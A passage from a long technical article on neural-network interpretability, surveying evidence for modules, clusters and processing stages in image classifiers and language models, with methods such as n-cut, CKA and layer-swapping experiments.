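| MNIST | No | 100% | 8.88 | 9.18 | 5 of 5 |
| 3,000 noise images | No | 100% | 8.75 | 9.15 | 10 of 10 |
| 60,000 noise images | No | 10% | 9.34 | 9.33 | 0 of 10 |
| MNIST | Yes | 97% | 8.35 | 9.25 | 5 of 5 |
| 3,000 noise images | Yes | 21% | 8.82 | 8.98 | 6 of 10 |

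Without dropout, the networks that memorised noise were as clusterable as those that learned to recognise digits. The networks that learned nothing were no more clusterable than shuffled versions of themselves, so clusters seem to come from learning and not from the training procedure alone.

Noise has no strokes or loops for a cluster to specialise in, so a low n-cut is no reason to think that the clusters of an MNIST network correspond to parts of digits. The clusters in the noise networks might still have a function, such as one storing the labels of some images and another storing the rest, but nobody could give such a cluster a helpful name. The match between the two kinds of network did not hold with dropout. The MNIST networks were then clearly more clusterable than the noise networks, most of which failed to memorise their labels.

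Some evidence suggests that the task does affect the clusters. Filan and colleagues put two digits side by side in one image. In the first task both digits were the same, and the network had to name the digit. In the second they were usually different, and the network had to add them and give the last digit of the sum, which favours reading the two halves separately. After pruning, all five networks trained on the second task had lower n-cuts than their shuffled versions (8.46 against 9.18 on average), while only three of five did on the first (8.92 against 9.04). However, the n-cut doesn't show whether one cluster read the left digit and another the right.

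### Importance and coherence

To test what such clusters do, Hod and colleagues, including Filan, started from the idea of a perfectly modular network. In such a network, every sub-task is necessary for good performance, and each has its own group of neurons that does nothing else. Disabling a group should therefore hurt the network, so they defined the group's importance as the resulting fall in accuracy. Neurons in the same group should also respond to the same features, a property they called coherence.

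To measure coherence with respect to classes, they disabled a group of neurons and took the difference between the worst-affected and least-affected class. To measure coherence with respect to visual features, they generated an image to excite the whole group and recorded how strongly the group responded. The table compares their clusters with random groups of the same size from the same layer. The scale runs from 0 to 2, and 1 means that a typical cluster scored the same as the random groups.

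| Network | Clusters based on | Fall in accuracy | Difference between classes | Response to one image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Weights | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | Activations | 1.13 | 0.86 | 1.07 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Weights | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | Activations | 0.93 | 0.68 | 1.33 |

A score of 1.21 corresponds to about one and a half times the damage of a random group, and 0.68 to about half. The low score is consistent with the finding that unusually many clusters were highly important, because many others ranked near the bottom when compared with random groups.

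In every row, disabling a cluster affected the classes more evenly than disabling a random group did, which rules out the simple idea of a "cat module" and a "truck module". The highest score for visual coherence, 1.33, is less impressive than it looks because Hod and colleagues formed those clusters by grouping neurons with correlated activations, and we would expect one image to excite such neurons together. The weight-based clusters in VGG-16 are a fairer test because they were formed without using activations, but their score is only 1.04.

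### What drives a neuron and what it affects

These results may be mixed because neurons can be alike in two ways. Suppose neurons A and B respond to a loop at the top of a digit, and C and D respond to a loop at the bottom. A and C raise the network's score for "8", while B and D lower its score for "1". Grouping the neurons by what drives them gives {A, B} and {C, D}, while grouping them by what they affect gives {A, C} and {B, D}. Both groupings are correct, but they have no pair in common.

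*Clustering units in neural networks* (2022) calls the first kind of similarity upstream and the second downstream. Lange, Rolnick and Kording measured upstream similarity by how strongly two units' activations vary together, and by whether the same small changes to the input affect both units. They measured downstream similarity by whether the two units push the outputs in the same directions, and by whether the effect of one unit on the loss depends on the activity of the other. They computed each of these four measures with and without a correction for scale, which gave eight in total. They then clustered the units in each layer by maximising the modularity score Q.

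Of 270 small networks trained on MNIST, the 249 that reached 80% accuracy were compared with 500 untrained ones. The upstream measures mostly agreed with each other about which units belonged together, as did the downstream measures, but the two groups of measures agreed little with each other. The upstream measures agreed among themselves only after training. The downstream measures agreed among themselves about as much in untrained networks, so their agreement is poor evidence of learned structure.

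Researchers can test a module by identifying the inputs that excite it, or by disabling it and watching the output. The first test shows what activates the group and the second shows what the group affects, so a group can pass one and fail the other without a mistake in either.

Dropout raised Q more than anything else Lange and colleagues tried, although they had expected it to lower modularity by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters hardly changed, but the units within each cluster became near copies of one another, presumably because a copy can stand in when dropout switches a unit off. Lange and colleagues think this may also explain why dropout made Filan and colleagues' networks more clusterable. If so, part of that effect comes from redundancy rather than a division of labour.

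Lange and colleagues used small networks and a simple task, and they admit that digit recognition may not have a meaningful modular solution. The two families of measures might agree more closely on a richer task, but this would need to be tested.

### Training a network to be modular

If ordinary networks have only weak modules, we could try to train networks with strong ones. *Seeing is Believing* (2023) gives each neuron a position in space and penalises long connections, just as long nerve fibres use up a brain's resources. It also swaps neurons' positions during training to shorten the connections further. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) extends this approach to reinforcement learning, where a network learns to choose actions, and adds methods for finding and describing the resulting modules.

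Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, first measured how modular networks are without such help. Their measure, C, is the share of the squared weights in a layer that connect neurons in the same cluster. With two clusters, a network trained on CIFAR-10 scored 0.6, compared with 0.5 for an arbitrary division. Even this small difference may overstate the network's modularity, because the clusters were found by search and the arbitrary division was not. Golechha and colleagues conclude that the clusters are "highly enmeshed".

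They then trained networks to minimise

loss = ordinary loss − λC

where λ sets how much separation counts. They didn't let the network choose its clusters. They divided each layer beforehand into four equal blocks of adjacent neurons, and the penalty weakened the connections between blocks. In a small transformer that learned modular addition (addition that wraps round, as on a clock), they could separate the blocks completely while it still solved the task.

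In the abstracts of earlier versions of the paper, the researchers claimed that the clusters became specialised. In the third version, they report that the clusters specialised no more than the blocks of ordinary networks. On CIFAR-10, one block of the modular network was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks, but blocks of the ordinary network also specialised in particular classes. When the researchers fine-tuned a Gemma model on chemistry questions, the blocks showed hardly any specialisation in either the modular or the ordinary model, and the modular model performed worse.

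The third version does report a benefit. When Golechha and colleagues removed every connection not needed to recognise a given class, the remaining circuits had about 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. The penalty acted directly on only about 0.4% of the network's parameters, so it must have changed how the rest of the network works. Smaller circuits should be easier to study, but the researchers say the modules "do not yield the interpretability benefits that were expected".

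Modules made this way are weak evidence about ordinary networks, because they show that a network can do the task with separate parts but not that it would develop them without the penalty. The researcher may even have chosen which neurons belong to each module. Filan and colleagues gave neurons one of ten random tags before training, then weakened the starting weights between neurons with different tags and strengthened those between neurons with the same tag. After training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75 instead of 8.88, with almost no change in accuracy. If the final clusters follow these random tags, their boundaries come from the researchers, although training still determined what the neurons inside them do.

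None of this matters if a developer deploys the modular network itself, because its modules are then real parts of the system in use and an auditor can study them directly. But it would be a mistake to apply conclusions about the modular network to an ordinary one.

### Small groups in language models

Most of this work used image classifiers, but researchers have recently looked for similar groups in language models. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) grouped GPT-2's attention heads by the channels through which they communicate. It found five communities with a Q of 0.283, and partitions from different seeds were fairly similar (average adjusted Rand index 0.84). All five induction heads, which continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text, were in the same community for every seed. Five heads chosen at random would share a community about 0.2% of the time, though a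 stricter comparison would choose them from the same layers as the induction heads.

The largest study of neurons is by Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*. They ran Llama-3.1-8B on ten million prompts and gave each neuron in the feed-forward layers a score for its influence on the next token:

score = |h × ∂log p / ∂h|

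Here h is the neuron's activation and p is the probability of the model's preferred token. They linked two neurons if both were among the five highest scorers in their layers on the same prompts more often than expected by chance, then used a clustering algorithm to find communities of up to 128 neurons.

They tested the communities on new prompts by removing neurons and measuring the KL divergence between the old and new predictions, which is zero if they are identical. A community passed on a prompt if, within some set of layers, removing it changed the prediction a lot (a divergence of at least 0.7) and keeping it while removing nearly all the other feed-forward neurons changed the prediction little (at most 0.2). They also required that removing nearly all the neurons in those layers, including the community, change the prediction a lot, because otherwise any community would seem sufficient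 in layers that the model didn't need.

One community has six neurons in six layers and makes the model choose a word that begins with a vowel after "an". Of the 20,339 prompts on which the full community passed, 99.7% ended in "an". Shilov and colleagues also checked the label in the other direction, using 8,000 prompts that ended in "an", whether or not the community passed on them. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping only these six and four others, out of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The four others rank among the most influential neurons in their layers on more than 20% of all prompts.

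Removing any one of the six neurons made almost no difference on a sample of prompts where the community passed, with the other neurons in those layers already removed. Tests of single neurons could therefore have missed their role.

At least one community passed in at least one layer on 10.3% of all prompts. To check how much of this was chance, Shilov and colleagues swapped neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. In a smaller version of the experiment, real communities passed on 9.9% of prompts and shuffled ones on 2.9%. Communities based only on how active neurons were, ignoring their influence on the output, passed on at most 2.7%, slightly less than the shuffled ones. Finding groups that affect the output therefore seems to require measuring neurons' downstream effects, as we would expect from Lange and colleagues' results.

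These communities are much better evidence of function than a low n-cut, but they do not divide the whole model into modules. Passing in one layer explains only a small part of a prediction, and a single community passed in 12 or more layers on 3.3% of prompts. A language model sorted the communities by what they seemed to do and put 42% under common phrases, such as "each other", and 4% under retrieval and computation. Shilov and colleagues warn that these labels may be inaccurate.

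They also looked only at the last token of each prompt, and each run of the clustering algorithm could put a neuron in only one community. So some of the remaining 90% of prompts may depend on small groups that the method missed, and others may depend on computations spread over too many neurons for any small group to reproduce.

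## Can layers and stages be discovered rather than assigned?

Researchers also divide networks by depth, grouping successive steps of processing instead of neurons. An ordinary network can't show whether layers would form on their own, because its designer built them in. *Emergent Structures and Lifetime Structure Evolution in Artificial Neural Networks* (Golkar, 2019) therefore starts with a network that has no layers.

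### A network without layers

The Unstructured Recursive Network (URN) is a single pool of S neurons, any of which can connect to any other. If N is the list of their activations, the update rule is

N⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = φ(WN⁽ˡ⁾ + b)

where W is an S × S matrix of weights, b is a list of constants and φ is a simple nonlinear function. At the start, the first few neurons hold the input and the rest are at zero. The network applies the same rule I times, and the last few neurons then give the answer.

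A layered network is a special case of this design. Suppose W connects the input only to group A, A only to group B, and B only to the output. The first update then fills A, the second fills B and the third produces the answer. Golkar started from dense random weights and tested whether training would lead to a W of this kind. The training loss was

loss = classification loss + c_W |W| + c_N Σ|N⁽ˡ⁾|

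The second term adds up the sizes of all the weights, and the third adds up all the activations over the I updates. Both are sparsity penalties, which push weights and activations towards zero.

In the main example, a network with 5,000 neurons and four updates learned to tell which of two concentric shells a point came from. Only about 123 neurons were still active after training. Golkar sorted them by the update at which they first became active and found three hidden layers of about 115, 4 and 3 neurons. Setting all the other weights to zero did not change the output, so the layered network accounts for what the trained network does on this task.

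### What the design had already decided

Golkar points out that the number of layers equals I by construction. The network receives its input only at the start, and each update overwrites the output neurons. A signal therefore has to pass through W exactly four times, producing three sets of hidden activations, and training could not have changed the number of hidden layers.

The sorting also makes the network look more layered. If a neuron first becomes active at the second update, a neuron that was active at the first must have switched it on, so sorting by first activation will always show connections from each group to the next. Even with this sorting, neurons could stay active over several updates and feed back into each other. The activity penalty discourages this, because a neuron equally active in all four updates incurs four times the penalty of one active in a single update.

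Golkar reports the layered result for high penalties and says that no theory yet explains it. The penalties probably account for much of the result, and training the same network with weaker penalties would show how much. But training determined how many neurons remained in each layer.

In a second version, the output neurons added each update to their previous value, so the answer could be ready early. Only one hidden layer remained on the same task, so the small second and third layers of the original network were probably just carrying the answer forward until the fourth update.

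This is better evidence that depth can emerge, although the activity penalty also favours shallow networks. On CIFAR-10, a harder task, the network used all four updates, which Golkar takes as a sign that depth follows difficulty. But four was the limit, so this result doesn't show how many layers the task needs. We would have to raise the limit and see whether the number of layers stopped growing.

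In the CIFAR-10 network, each neuron also had a position, and training penalized long connections. After training, most connections were short and ran forwards. The short connections result directly from the penalty, but they seem to suit images, because test accuracy was 52%, a 10% improvement over the same network without the penalty.

### Four proposed stages in language models

The designer of a transformer fixes its layers, so only their grouping into stages could be discovered. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers and swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2 and Pythia models with 12 to 48 layers. When they deleted a layer, the residual stream passed unchanged from the layer before it to the layer after it.

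Deleting a layer or swapping two neighbouring layers left the models with 72–95% of their original prediction accuracy, without retraining. The main exception was the first layer, where deleting or moving it ruined the predictions. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia, but not in GPT-2. Among the middle layers, swapping two neighbours did less harm than deleting one, so their exact order seems to matter little.

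Lad and colleagues combined these results with other measurements and proposed four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine pieces of words and names into single items | The model fails without its first layer, and early attention goes more to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up a description of the text | Probes become more accurate, but intermediate predictions hardly improve |
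| Prediction ensembling | Turn the description into likely next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear from about the midpoint |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that are no longer useful and adjust the final probabilities | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The intermediate predictions come from the logit lens, which applies the model's final output step to the residual stream after an earlier layer. Much of the probe evidence comes from other researchers' work.

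Lad and colleagues call their evidence tentative and the boundaries between stages "fuzzy", and say several stages can happen at once. They also averaged over many tokens, so some kinds of token may follow a different pattern.

### Cutting a gradual change into parts

Averaging over tokens can hide a sharp boundary. If every token changes abruptly but each does so at a different layer, the average changes gradually. An analyst can also easily mistake a gradual change for a sharp boundary. Suppressing neurons begin to outnumber promoting neurons at a specific layer, but this can happen even when both counts change gradually.

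Suppose some measurement rises by the same amount at each of 24 layers. If we cut the network into four stages of six layers and replace each layer's value with its stage average, the averages account for 94% of the variation. This is weak evidence for four stages, because moving all three boundaries by one layer lowers the figure by only 0.3 percentage points. If the measurement instead had four flat stretches with equal jumps between them, the averages would account for all the variation with boundaries at the jumps, and moving the boundaries by one layer would lower the figure by about 8 points.

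In the deletion experiments, the sharpest contrast is between the first layer and the rest. Lad and colleagues regard the first layer as an extension of the embedding, so this contrast doesn't show where detokenization ends. They describe a "phase transition" around the midpoint, where the intermediate predictions begin to approach the final one. This transition is a change in how fast the predictions approach the final one, and it is steeper in some model families than in others.

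Later work supports parts of the division but disagrees on the details. *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models* (2025) finds some aspects of detokenization in the weights alone. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes layer behaviour as changing "sharply in depth", and cites a proposal by Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues for three stages instead of four. One of its measures is how widely attention spreads over earlier tokens. This spread often peaks in early layers but can also be high in the middle layers of Llama models, so the measure may place a boundary differently in different architectures.

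*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) studies transformers that make predictions from tables of data. It reports gradual change within blocks of similar layers and more drastic change between them, as we would expect from real boundaries. But it argues that the stages are spread over the layers differently in these models. Two models that process their input more thoroughly before the first layer depended less on that layer. Where a stage begins may therefore depend on how much processing the designer has put before the first layer.

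The clearest test uses data whose structure is known. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) studied transformers trained on a known grammar, which made it possible to compare each layer with the right answer. The models learned in phases, first short-range statistics and then more abstract parts of the grammar. When a model had as many layers as the grammar had levels, a linear probe could read the best prediction for phase k after layer k.

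The researchers drew a boundary at the middle layer, where they found the most abstract information. A peak like this occurs at a definite layer, but the information could still build up gradually before it. They also chose to match the number of layers to the grammar, and nobody knows the matching number for ordinary text.

### Measuring how similar two layers are

Another way to look for stages is to search for runs of similar layers. We can't simply compare two layers neuron by neuron, because they may differ in size and their neurons have no common order. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two layers arrange the same inputs. Let X and Y hold the activations of the two layers, with one row per input and each column's average subtracted. The linear version is

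CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. We can get the same number by making a table for each layer with the dot product of every pair of inputs, and then taking the cosine similarity of the two tables. CKA is 1 if the tables are proportional to each other and 0 if they are unrelated.

Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change CKA. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property, but didn't want the measure to ignore unequal stretching too. They proved that a measure that does can't distinguish layers that have at least as many neurons as there are inputs, if the inputs' activations are linearly independent. In their tests, CKA reliably matched corresponding layers in networks trained from different starting weights.

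CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Suppose one direction accounts for half the variance in each of two layers, and 50 other directions account for 1% each. If the layers agree perfectly on the first direction and are completely unrelated in the other 50, then

CKA = 0.5² / (0.5² + 50 × 0.01²) ≈ 0.98

Two layers can therefore look almost identical even when half of their variance has nothing in common. A few unusual inputs can also dominate the score. Suppose two layers have identical activations on many varied inputs. If we move one input's activations far enough from the rest in only one layer, their CKA can fall close to zero.

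### Blocks of similar layers

Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, computed CKA for every pair of layers in image classifiers of different sizes. Large networks had a long run of layers that were all very similar to one another, which they called the block structure. Smaller networks also developed blocks when they had less training data, so the block structure depends on a network's size relative to its data.

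It would be natural to call such a block a stage. Within it, linear probes hardly became more accurate from layer to layer, and deleting some of the layers had little effect on accuracy. A block appeared in every training run, but its size and position varied, and the activations inside it were very different from one run to the next. In each network, a single direction explained most of the variance in these layers, and the block nearly disappeared when Nguyen and colleagues removed that direction.

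*On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations* (Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith, 2022) found that a small group of images was responsible for the block structure. Most images had small values along the main direction, but some had values orders of magnitude larger. These dominant images had blue backgrounds in one network and white backgrounds in another with the same design but a different seed. A plain blue image activated the first network's layers even more strongly than the original photograph did, while a plain white image had a much weaker effect.

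The researchers then left the most dominant 10% of images out of the comparison. The blocks disappeared in all three networks they examined, and in one of them leaving out 1% was enough.

### An artefact or a wrong description?

The blocks are not simply artefacts of the method of analysis. The large activations are visible without CKA, plain images can trigger them, and varying the colours of the training images weakens the blocks. The method does affect how the pattern looks, since linear CKA shows especially strong blocks and other versions of CKA show different ones. But in every version that Nguyen and colleagues tried, the blocks disappeared when they removed the dominant images.

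The blocks are a real property, but they are easy to describe wrongly. Their layers pass along a strong response to certain backgrounds, but the similarity between them largely comes from a minority of images, so it is misleading to say that they represent images in general in nearly the same way.

The deletion results are separate evidence and still suggest that some of these layers are redundant. However, redundant layers needn't have similar activations, because a layer can change an image's activations a lot without making the image's class any easier to read from them. Deleting layers and measuring accuracy separately for dominant and ordinary images would help connect the two findings.

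Networks don't need the blocks to perform well. In the 2022 study, Nguyen and colleagues added a training penalty whenever one direction explained more than 20% of a layer's variance. This eliminated the blocks without reducing accuracy. One deep network reached 94.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with the penalty and 94.4% without it. Another improved from 74.0% to 75.2% on CIFAR-100. The researchers warn that the penalty may have had other effects on training, so the gain doesn't prove that blocks are harmful.

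### A similarity score that ignores the proposed map

A high CKA means that two layers arrange inputs similarly, but it does not show which direction in one corresponds to which direction in the other. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* demonstrates the difference with four pairs of layers from Pythia models of different sizes. For each pair, the researchers fitted a linear map that predicts the second model's activations from the first's. Their descriptive criterion accepted a map if either its R² on held-out text or the CKA of the two layers was above 0.5. R² is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

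They then added a random rotation to each map. The median R² fell from 0.82 to −0.96, which is much worse than guessing the average, while the median CKA stayed at 0.61. The rotation could not have changed CKA, even with more data, because CKA is computed only from the two sets of activations and not from the map.

The researchers tested five kinds of null on each pair, including rotated maps, maps fitted to shuffled pairings and a second model with random weights. The criterion accepted 12 of the 20 nulls. CKA alone would also have accepted 12, and R² alone would have accepted only two. That count of 12 depends on which nulls they chose. The criterion rejected every null in their first set, and the researchers then replaced that set with harder ones. If two layers have a high CKA, the criterion will accept every wrong map between them, so adding more rotations would raise the share it accepts.

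The intervention test does depend on the map. It changes the first model's activations at one position, sends the change through the map into the second model, and compares how the two models' predictions shift. The median correlation between the shifts was 0.80 for the genuine maps and about zero for every kind of null. The test accepted all four genuine maps and rejected all 20 nulls. In protein models, the descriptive criterion accepted 12 of 15 nulls, but none passed once the intervention test was added. The method works only if both models have the same set of possible outputs.

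The same problem can arise within one network. A layer that only rotated the activations would have a CKA of 1 with the layer before it. But if we deleted that layer, later layers could process the activations incorrectly, because those layers depend on particular directions. So we need to delete or swap the layers in a block before claiming that they are interchangeable.

### Testing a stage boundary

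A researcher who claims that one stage ends at layer 12 and another begins at layer 13 should first look for a change point, a layer where a measurement jumps or starts to change at a different rate. The researcher should choose the measurement in advance, locate the change using some texts, and check on other texts that a curve with a break at that layer fits better than an equally flexible smooth curve.

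The break should also appear at a similar depth in most networks retrained from new starting weights, since testing on new texts alone can't rule out a quirk of one network.

The null model should contain gradual change but no boundary. Shuffling the order of the layers is too weak a test, since any steady trend would pass it. To test for a change in speed, we can shuffle the changes from each layer to the next, which keeps the total change but mixes the fast and slow parts. This won't work for a single jump, because shuffling would only move the jump to another layer. To test for a jump, we need smooth curves with a realistic amount of random variation. In either case, we have to search each null sample for its best boundary, as we did with the real network.

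Finally, interventions should have different effects on the two sides of the boundary. If layer 12 finishes building features and layer 13 begins turning them into predictions, swapping these two should do more damage than swapping 11 with 12 or 13 with 14. Deleting attention should do more damage before the boundary than after it, and the reverse should hold for feed-forward components. These differences should be larger than we would expect from depth alone.

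By these standards, the special role of the first layer has good support, but the boundary near the midpoint has less. Lad and colleagues found that the middle layers are robust to swaps, which gives little sign of a strict order there. Swaps might also do little harm because many layers contribute to the same prediction. If the effects of deleting layers change steadily through the middle of a network, a curve of those effects would describe that region more accurately than two named stages.

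## Do systems built to organise themselves yield structure that can be read?

Most researchers who look for modules or stages study networks built for other purposes. Some designers have instead built systems meant to organise themselves, hoping that people can read the resulting structure directly. Even in these systems, the designer fixes one part and the system learns another, and we can discover something new only from the learned part.

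### Kohonen's map

Teuvo Kohonen introduced the self-organising map in 1982. It is a grid of nodes, and each node holds a weight vector w with as many numbers as a data point. For each data point x, the algorithm finds the node whose weights are closest to x. It then moves this winner, and the winner's neighbours on the grid, towards x:

wᵢ ← wᵢ + α hᵢ (x − wᵢ), where hᵢ = exp(−‖rᵢ − r_c‖² / 2s²)

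Here rᵢ is the position of node i on the grid, r_c is the winner's position, α is the learning rate and s sets how far the winner's influence reaches. Suppose α is 0.1, s is 1 and the data point is the number 5. A winner with weight 4 moves to 4.1. The next node on the grid has weight 2 and moves by 0.1 × 0.61 × 3, to about 2.18. Over many data points, neighbouring nodes come to represent similar data.

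Training changes only the weights, so the map learns what each node represents. The analyst chooses the number of nodes, the shape of the grid and how quickly α and s shrink. If s shrinks to nearly zero, only the winning node moves and the rule becomes a version of k-means, with the number of groups fixed in advance.

The grid can also impose a false shape. If we train a line of ten nodes on the hues of a colour wheel, the line bends round the wheel until its ends nearly meet. Nodes 1 and 10 represent similar hues, although they are at opposite ends of the map. To look for real gaps, we can measure the distance between the learned weight vectors of neighbouring nodes, which is large where the map crosses a gap in the data. Some later versions let the grid grow during training, but the analyst still sets how readily it grows.

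### Learning a hierarchy from a sequence

*Dynamical Equations with Bottom-up Self-Organizing Properties Learn Accurate Dynamical Hierarchies* (Vargas, Foong and Zhang, 2023) presents Hierarchical TSFMap, a system that does not use a grid. It reads a long sequence of items and gives each item a point w in a space of a few dimensions. The points start at random positions and move so that items that often occur close together in the sequence end up close together in the space.

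At each time step, the system divides the items into those that occurred recently and the rest. Let p be the centre of the recent items' points and q the centre of the others. Each point then feels a force:

- recent items: 6(p − w)/‖w − p‖
- other items: 3(w − q)/‖w − q‖ + 2(w − p)/‖w − p‖²

The force changes the point's velocity, which changes its position. The centre p therefore attracts recent items and repels the others. Vargas and colleagues call this an attractor-repeller pair. The attraction is Hebbian, after Donald Hebb's idea that neurons active together strengthen their connection, and the repulsion is anti-Hebbian. The push away from q would send the points outwards forever, but the system rescales all positions after each step. The points settle near the surface of a sphere. Small groups form first and then gather into larger ones.

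These equations contain no loss function, so they don't specify which grouping is right. But Vargas and colleagues chose the strengths 6, 3 and 2 because those values gave the best results. If "best" meant the highest scores on problems with known answers, those answers indirectly influenced the rule.

The dynamics produce only positions. The groups come from a separate step, which applies ordinary hierarchical clustering to those positions and picks the levels where the distance between successive merges jumps most.

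### Recovering a hierarchy that someone planted

Vargas and colleagues tested the system on sequences generated by a random walk over the leaves of a tree. The walk moves between two leaves, or items, with a probability proportional to (2/d)³, where d is the number of branches on the path between them. In a tree with two groups of three items, the path has two branches between items in the same group, for a weight of 1, and four between items in different groups, for a weight of 1/8. Each item has two others in its group and three outside it, so the walk stays in its group 2/(2 + 3/8), or 84%, of the time.

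Items in the same lowest-level group are all equally far from any given item outside it, so they all have the same chance of moving to any given other group. The lowest level is therefore strongly lumpable, and a method that fails to find it has missed real structure. Few natural sequences are likely to have groups that fit this condition so well.

In three problems the tree was uneven, for example with one group much larger than the others. In the other five the tree changed halfway through, by splitting groups, swapping them or adding levels. The score was normalised mutual information:

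NMI = 2I(Ŷ; Y) / (H(Ŷ) + H(Y))

Y is the true grouping at one level, Ŷ is the system's grouping, I is the information they share and H is entropy. NMI is 1 when the two groupings match perfectly. Vargas and colleagues averaged it over the true levels. Their system beat four alternatives on seven of the eight problems, and they describe its results as near-optimal on four of the five that changed.

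The scoring is lenient in two ways. First, NMI does not correct for chance. If the truth is two groups of four items and a method leaves all eight items separate, it still scores 2 × 1/(3 + 1) = 0.5. Second, if the system produces more levels than the tree has, only the most distinct ones count, so extra levels do not lower the score.

Two of the alternatives were also at a disadvantage when the tree changed, because they counted transitions over the entire sequence and so mixed data from the old tree with data from the new one. Counting only recent transitions might have let them adapt too, so these five problems partly test whether a method discounts old data.

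The planted trees show that the system can find a real hierarchy. But Vargas and colleagues didn't try a null model without one, so we don't know how often the system finds a hierarchy that isn't there. A suitable test would be a walk around a ring of items, with each step equally likely to go to either neighbour. The final step would still output a level for the ring, because some jump between merges is always the largest. A hierarchy in real data should therefore produce clearly larger jumps than those found in many such rings.

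The paper also tests the system on two real social networks, again presented as random walks. One records friendships in a karate club of 34 members that later split into two factions, and the other records which of 62 dolphins spent time together. At the most distinct level, the system's groups matched the known ones fairly well. It also found smaller groups inside the factions, but no true answer is recorded at that level, and the paper offers them "as a reference, rather than a ground truth". One club member had weak ties to both factions, but the system couldn't place him between them, so he appears in the final tree as an ordinary member of one side.

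### The neuron graph of a language model

A more ambitious example is the Dragon Hatchling (BDH), a language model developed by the company Pathway. In *The Dragon Hatchling*, Kosowski, Uznański and colleagues (2025), who work at Pathway, describe it as inherently interpretable. Their largest models had about a billion parameters and performed roughly as well as GPT-2-style transformers on translation.

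The version they train keeps nearly all its weights in three matrices. One of them, E, compresses the activations of n neurons into d numbers, and the other two, Dₓ and D_y, expand those numbers back to n. In a typical small model n is 32,768 and d is only 256. One step of processing is

z → max(0, DEz)

where z holds the activations, D is either of the two expanding matrices and negative results become zero. The product G = DₓE has one entry for every ordered pair of neurons, and Gᵢⱼ is how strongly activity in neuron j pushes neuron i. We can therefore read G as a graph of neurons, although the model never stores it.

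Kosowski and colleagues built the graph in a model with 24 million parameters. Its neurons form four sets of 8,192, called heads, so G consists of 16 blocks. In each of five models trained from different seeds, 12 of the 16 blocks had the spread of values that the researchers expected. They analysed one of these blocks in detail and call it representative. It describes how the neurons of a single head affect one another.

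They then needed a threshold, because compressing thousands of neurons into 256 numbers adds noise to every entry. This noise should be negative about as often as positive, so an excess of large positive entries suggests real connections. They judged from the histogram that this excess begins to dominate at about 1.2. That threshold leaves 46,820 entries, or 0.07% of the block, which is fewer than six outgoing links per neuron.

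The exact threshold doesn't matter much. Modularity, which compares the number of links inside groups with the number expected by chance, peaks at a threshold of about 1.0 and stays almost constant until the graph has well over a million links. In this range, the modularity of random graphs and random low-rank matrix products quickly drops to zero. The comparison with the matrix products shows that compression alone doesn't produce the modules.

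Pathway's *What trained BDH models reveal* (2026) shows the same 46,820 links but describes the model as having 8,192 neurons. According to the paper, those 8,192 neurons are one head of a model with four times as many.

### Are the modules spontaneous?

Pathway says that the modules emerge spontaneously and that the graph has the properties "the model was designed to develop". Both statements can be true. Nobody assigned neurons to modules, and Kosowski and colleagues used no penalty to encourage sparse connections, but they attribute the emergent effects largely to their design choices, such as the large number of neurons and the rule that activations can't be negative.

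They also give a theoretical reason to expect modules. Suppose a signal is active on a set A of hidden nodes, a neuron has links to a set B, and the two sets share C nodes. For a random compression, the neuron can estimate

ϱ = √(|C|/|A| × |C|/|B|)

with an error of the order of √(log n / d), or about 0.2 in the small model. If A has 100 nodes and B has 50, an overlap of 40 gives ϱ ≈ 0.57, which stands out from the noise. An overlap of 5 gives 0.07, which doesn't. A neuron can therefore respond reliably to signals from its own community and ignore the rest.

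This explains how the network could use modules, but it doesn't prove that training must produce them, so the measurements still matter. It does make some modularity in BDH less surprising than it would be in a network designed without modules in mind. The designers didn't decide which neurons belong together or what each group handles, which is what a reader would most like to know. The analysis of the graph covers its overall shape and doesn't identify the function of any module.

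The network's shape can be described in more than one way. A few neurons have very many links, and the researchers see a core of well-connected neurons surrounded by a sparse periphery, which they call consistent with modules. A network can have both a core and modules, but a single core with a periphery is a different pattern from several separate communities and would suggest a different way of dividing the model.

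In another experiment, the researchers started from an English–Spanish model and trained one copy to translate between English and French and another between English and Portuguese. They then joined the two models by placing their neurons side by side. Without further training, the combined model translated into English almost as well as the separate models, with a loss of 0.40 against 0.36 for French and 0.39 against 0.34 for Portuguese. But when it translated from English it mixed the languages, and the loss rose from 0.31 to 0.77 for French and from 0.33 to 0.86 for Portuguese. The researchers made these two modules themselves, so the experiment provides little evidence about whether modules found in one trained network would separate as cleanly.

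A grouping that the designers impose can still reveal something about how the trained model works. Each BDH neuron has a fixed frequency, chosen by the designers rather than by training, which affects how its memory changes over time. When a model read a random word and then repetitions of it, about 4.0–7.5% of the neurons in one layer were active while it memorised the word, and about 2.5% during the repetitions. Kosowski and colleagues sorted the neurons by frequency and found that this difference was largest in the slow half.

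### The currency synapse

BDH also has a temporary memory, which the researchers describe as a set of synapses. There is one for each ordered pair of neurons. In simplified form, the strength of a synapse after each token is

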